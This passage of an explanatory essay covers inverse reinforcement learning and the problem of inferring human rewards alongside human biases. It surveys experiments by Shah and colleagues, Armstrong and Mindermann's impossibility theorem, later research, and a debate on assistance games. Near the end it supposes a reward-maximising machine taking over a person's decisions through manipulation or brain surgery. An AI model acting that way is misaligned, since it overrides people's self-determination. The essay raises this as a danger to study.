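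Shah and colleagues also measured how well each inferred pair predicted a demonstrator's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different wall positions. For the optimal demonstrator, Algorithm 2 without the starting point predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the full algorithm. The version without the starting point also predicted best for every other demonstrator. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's actions but recovered 98.1% of the reward.

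These accuracies are a rough measure, because several actions are often equally good and a method can pick a different one from the demonstrator. Still, a developer who picked the method with the highest predictive accuracy would have picked the one that learned least about what the demonstrator wanted. Christiano had warned of this in 2015, and it happened here in a small experiment with an ordinary neural network.

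### Does the network cost more than it gains?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network as a planner dwarfs the benefit of learning biases. Their evidence is the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, Algorithm 1 86.9% and Algorithm 2 88.5%. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but in its full results that figure belongs to a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn.)

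Part of the loss probably comes from the network's short horizon. Each round of value iteration carries information about a reward roughly one square further, so the network's ten rounds were not enough to cross a 14×14 grid. Tamar and colleagues had used more rounds for larger grids for this reason. Shah told Filan he thought the horizon was too short for the network to represent optimal planning exactly.

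However, the optimal demonstrator has no bias to learn, so testing on it can reveal the network's drawbacks but not its benefit. Without noise, the exact planner beat Algorithm 1 on all six demonstrators, even though its assumption of optimality was wrong for five of them. With noise, its performance often collapsed, falling to 8.7% on two demonstrators and about 48% on the two hyperbolic discounters. Its overall average of 71.9% is well below that of either algorithm.

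Comparing the exact planner with the network that also assumes optimality measures the loss from using a network more directly. The network averages 4.9 percentage points less. Replacing the assumption of optimality with a learned planner gains 19.4 points with Algorithm 2 and 22.5 with Algorithm 1. So the claim holds for demonstrators without noise, where the network loses about 9 points and learning gains almost nothing, but not for all twelve demonstrators.

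The paper does not report a comparison with an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and that comparison would settle the matter. Such a planner might have beaten both algorithms, and Shah expected it to do better than the network version.

The experiment's conditions also favored its assumptions. Each demonstrator had the same bias in all 8,000 tasks, whereas Shah and colleagues expect real people to have different biases in different kinds of task. Most of the demonstrators were close to optimal. Rewards depended only on the square, which excludes the greedy pair from the previous section because that pair needs a reward for each action. The results therefore show that weak assumptions can be enough in small grids when they are true, but not how quickly the method fails when they are only roughly true, as they would be for real people.

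### Later work

Knowing some rewards makes the network planner unnecessary. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The network came close to the highest possible score on the benchmark from the 2019 paper and also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks. This approach removed the approximation error but not the normative assumption, because it still needs examples with known rewards, and the people it later observes have to behave like the people in those examples.

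In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how useful a correct model of someone's biases is by giving the observer the planner and having it infer only the reward function. They simulated biased people by changing one part of the value iteration formula at a time. For example, a lower γ makes a person short-sighted, and distorted probabilities make them optimistic or pessimistic. They then measured how much probability the observer gave to the true reward function in small random environments, a gridworld and a driving simulation.

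Biased people often revealed more about their rewards than rational ones. In the random environments, every type of bias except a form of loss aversion had this effect at some strength, given enough data. This is because rational people with different wants may act identically. A rational person who prefers cake to fruit always takes the cake, whether the preference is slight or strong. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often the more they prefer it, so the frequency shows the strength of the preference.

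In the driving simulation, the observer had to choose among four reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. Watching this driver gave the observer about as much information as ruling out two of the four candidates.

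This advantage depends on the observer knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its guess before seeing any behaviour. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This result is encouraging for researchers modelling specific biases, but it doesn't weaken the theorem, because someone still has to tell the observer which type of bias people have.

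Shah and colleagues had recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what psychologists know about particular biases. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, applied this approach to biases in attention. They simulated 1,000 drivers who differed in how readily they noticed ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and estimated these tendencies from 125 trips per driver. The estimates were better for cones than for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers mostly attended to parked cars whatever their bias. The researchers knew the drivers' rewards, so they were carrying out the first half of Algorithm 1 with a psychological model in place of a flexible network.

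An observer can also detect some biases by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who learns by trial and error which of several options pays off. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time but the person notices only half of its successes. They will act like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 40% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell them apart. For confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe, the paper proves that an observer can detect a strong enough bias by making an option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased person gives the option up while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test can fail for biases that do not depend on the person's beliefs, such as overlooking half of all successes.

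Horter and colleagues applied the idea of modelling biases to the training of chatbots. Instead of one fixed β for all human judgements, their method gives each comparison between two answers its own:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, k sets how sharply the weight drops, and θ sets the point at which it drops. The researchers tested this weighting on a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases, using simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

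With a fixed β, the trained chatbot gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. Changing the constant made little difference, because it scales all the judgements equally and the biased ones remain in the majority. For the correct judgements to outweigh the biased ones, the method has to give each biased judgement less than a third of the weight of a correct one. With the variable β, the chatbot was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

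The improvement depended on how well the language model recognised each bias. For the 21 types of bias it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the rise was at most one percentage point. For some types, the language model's judgements were systematically backwards, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples per type to detect and reverse these judgements. They could label the examples because the questions had an answer key, but there is no answer key for whether a person who stays on the sofa would rather be at the gym.

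## How an impossibility theorem directs research

In December 2020, Filan asked Shah on AXRP whether learning a person's biases and wants together was "literally impossible". Shah agreed that it was, unless researchers added assumptions, and described the experiment as a test of possible assumptions. Assumption 1 depends on a preference for simplicity, but Shah pointed out that people also rely on simplicity whenever they expect the future to resemble the past. For example, people expect the sun to shine tomorrow, even though no observation rules out an invisible god who will turn it off.

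Computer scientists often use impossibility proofs as Shah did, to find out what a method has to contain. For example, identical computers connected in a ring cannot choose a leader by following fixed rules, because if they run in step, they all do the same thing. The proof depends on the rules being fixed, so designers let each computer flip coins. Eventually the results differ, and one computer can become the leader.

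In *No-Go Theorems*, Dardashti (2021) describes a similar pattern in physics, where a no-go theorem is a proof that physicists cannot reach some goal. Such a proof combines the goal with physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, and the theory or model the physicists are working in. It shows that these conflict, but not which to give up.

In 1967, for instance, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time cannot be combined with the symmetries that relate different kinds of particle, except in a trivial way that leaves the two independent. Most work on the problem stopped. By 1974, three groups of physicists had combined them in what is now called supersymmetry, using a more general kind of algebra than the one assumed in the proof. Dardashti concludes that physicists should at first treat a no-go theorem as a guide to possible ways forward.

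Theorem 1 is mathematically sound, but researchers don't have to accept its premises. It assumes that the person could have any planner and that the observer knows only the person's policy. It is an obstacle mainly for people who want a reward function that a machine can maximise. Researchers have tried dropping each of the two assumptions, and they have also tried doing without such a reward function.

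### Restricting the planner

The usual restriction is Boltzmann rationality. Filan suggested that the many biases listed in Shah and colleagues' paper were a good argument for this assumption, since it says so little about how people go wrong. By 2020 Shah mostly agreed. He thought a model of a person should give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann formula does both.

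Shah still expected the model to fail on systematic biases. If a person always makes the same mistake, an observer with this model and the right reward function must conclude that the same random error happened by chance every time.

No simple formula will match human behavior exactly, so it matters how wrong a formula can be before the inferred reward function becomes misleading. A wrong β does little harm, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that even mild errors about the discount factor γ, or about how a person's actions affect the world, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

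This can happen with γ. Suppose someone skips a chore that has a burden of 1 unit today and a benefit in 30 days. An observer who puts γ at 0.99 per day will infer that the benefit is worth less than 1.4 units to them. If γ is really 0.9, the benefit could be worth up to 23.6 units and the person would still skip the chore.

This is worrying because hyperbolic discounting and overconfidence are errors of these kinds. However, the result describes the worst case, not the typical one. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that a roughly correct model of a bias often still helps.

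Economists have restricted planners in a similar way since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with economists' models of people who make a series of choices over time. The two fields independently derived the same formula for choice probabilities but interpret it differently. In the economists' models, people always make the best choice, and their choices look random only because the observer lacks some of the information they have.

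Suppose a driver takes the slower of two roads on 27% of trips. IRL researchers usually treat those trips as noise, while an economist would assume that the driver had a good reason each time, such as an errand. Both accounts fit the data equally well, but a navigation program should correct the driver under the first and not under the second. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 therefore also arises between two standard interpretations of a single formula.

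Assuming rational choice still leaves economists with more unknowns than data. For example, with ten situations and three actions in each, a policy consists of 20 independent probabilities, since the three in each situation add up to 1, but the reward function has 30 values. If economists already know the person's beliefs and discount factor, they can reduce the unknowns to 20 by assuming the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation.

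Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed rewards are wrong, the model will still fit the person's behaviour perfectly, but its reward function will be wrong and its predictions for new circumstances may fail. Suppose a driver can reach a junction only by turning left from home, and an economist assumes that one of the turns at the junction has a reward of −10 when it is really 0. To match the driver's behaviour, the model has to lower the reward for every other turn at the junction by 10 too, and add 9 to the reward for turning left at home. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a loss of 10 one step later is equivalent to a loss of 9 now, so the changes cancel out and the model predicts the same behaviour.

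Now suppose roadworks turn the left-hand road into a loop back home. A machine maximising the mistaken reward function would earn 9 for every lap and might never drive to work.

The anchor assumption is safer when the reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about their chances with each direction of serve. Algorithm 1 used the same strategy when it learned the planner from tasks with known rewards.

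Restricted planners can also work well in narrow domains. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers applied IRL to 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano had expected a crude model of human error to be good enough for tasks like this. Economists have also shown that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so making them doesn't require choosing one of those functions.

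### Looking for evidence beyond behaviour

An observer might also learn from how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must either call, which ends the hand and pays the winner, or fold. She has a full house of three kings and two tens, and loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls.

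Alice may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs Alice could be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, in order to win. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%, in order to lose. An observer who could read the program would therefore know what Alice wanted, which the call alone does not reveal.

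Theorem 1 doesn't cover this kind of evidence, because it defines a planner only as a rule that turns reward functions into policies and leaves out the steps in between. But the observer still has to assume that the variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning stands for her chance of winning, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

It would be easier to work out what Alice wanted by watching her play other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people could find out this way, but only because people already make many normative assumptions about each other. An example from AXRP shows why observing more situations is not enough by itself. Shah said that someone who eats cake might seem not to care about a long life, and Filan pointed out that the same person puts on a seatbelt. Shah replied that an observer who assumes perfect rationality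 can explain both by concluding that the person minds dying in a violent accident but does not mind dying of whatever cake causes.

One objection raised in online discussion was that people also say what they want. Armstrong replied that interpreting speech requires assumptions too. What a person would say when asked is part of their policy, so Theorem 1 already covers it. Someone on the sofa who says they would rather be at the gym may mean it or may want to sound disciplined. The answer can also depend on how the question is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which the order of the questions changed people's judgements of their own values.

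The objection is still good in practice. Most people would accept the short assumption that people mostly mean what they say about their wants. This assumption would rule out the double negative, in which the person wants the opposite of what they say.

Experiments on the person raise the same issue. When Biechy and colleagues simulated their test for confirmation bias, it separated biased from unbiased users almost completely after 16 failures of an option that users were forced to pick, although the paper's proof guarantees this only after 260. A gentler version, which never forced users to pick the option, took 27 rounds, and an unbiased user experienced about ten failures.

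The test does not work for people who only overlook successes, since they see failures just as unbiased people do. Biechy and colleagues leave open which experiments would work for people who also mistake some failures for successes, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

A policy includes how a person would react to forced failures, so an observer who knows the whole policy would learn nothing new from these experiments. The experiments work because Biechy and colleagues compare only two kinds of user, who learn in the same way except for one bias. The researchers did not test the method on people, and they acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away. They also say developers should never fabricate outcomes.

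### Giving up on maximising a reward function

Shah started the project because he expected a superintelligent system to maximise some utility function and thought the task was to give it the right one. By the time of the podcast he no longer agreed, and was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He was also "not at all convinced" that the 2019 paper would matter for aligning very capable AI.

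Armstrong and Mindermann describe a danger in this goal that remains even if the machine has the right reward function. Suppose a person's imperfect planning earns them 500 units of reward over their life, and perfect planning would earn 600. A machine could gain the extra 100 units by taking over the person's decisions, through manipulation or even brain surgery. Most people would say this violates the person's self-determination, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that their mathematics does not yet capture that concept.

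Shah preferred machines that behave like good personal assistants. Such machines are unsure what the person wants, so they ask, and they obey explicit instructions. He thought assistance games capture this well. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore benefits from watching the person and asking questions when the answers become relevant, rather than asking about every possible situation at the start.

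Filan would rather have a machine that did a well-defined task, such as planning a city, than one that made his life better in general. He argued that planning a city must be easier, since it is only one of the many things a general assistant might have to do. People could also check afterwards whether the city existed and was any good. And if researchers said they were trying to build a machine that can plan a city, others could check whether their work helped.

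Shah saw little difference between the two. An assistant asked to plan a city would read about urban planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the client. It would learn much less than a fifth of what it needed to know by watching people attempt the task. Shah granted that planning a city takes less ability than helping with everything, but he thought that safety comes mostly from the machine trying to help, whatever its ability, and that an early assistant might only schedule meetings.

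Shah also thought that people could judge a general assistant, since those who hire human assistants can tell whether they are useful. Filan replied that they can tell because they give their assistants specific tasks. Shah answered that when he had mentioned that his newsletter could use a nicer design, two colleagues produced one, checking their plans with him along the way.

Shah's example shows that vague requests can work between people, but his colleagues already shared most of his assumptions about what a good design is. A machine that asks questions still needs normative assumptions to interpret the answers, but asking reduces the damage from wrong assumptions. If a machine wrongly believes that someone wants to go to the gym, and asks before booking a class, the person can say no.

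This protection is weaker when the bias also affects the answer. After six days of procrastination, Alice might well tell her assistant to take the paper off her to-do list.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that researchers have to add an assumption, but it doesn't show which one they should add. Armstrong and Mindermann considered Boltzmann rationality too strong an assumption, because it ignores systematic biases, and simplicity too weak. They saw "no reason for despair", since there is a lot of room between the two. They called an early version of Shah and colleagues' paper a promising first try.

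The theorem also assumes less than any working method does. IRL researchers don't allow every possible planner, so Theorem 1 does not show that any particular system will fail. A developer who assumes Boltzmann rationality needs to know how far real people depart from it and how much those departures matter. Finding this out takes experiments and results about specific errors.

The theorem also does not show whether a goal is worth pursuing. The physicists who discovered supersymmetry were not trying to get around Coleman and Mandula's proof, and their first papers did not mention it. Shah accepted Theorem 1 both when he ran the experiment and when he doubted its importance, but his view of whether a superintelligent system would be a utility maximiser had changed.
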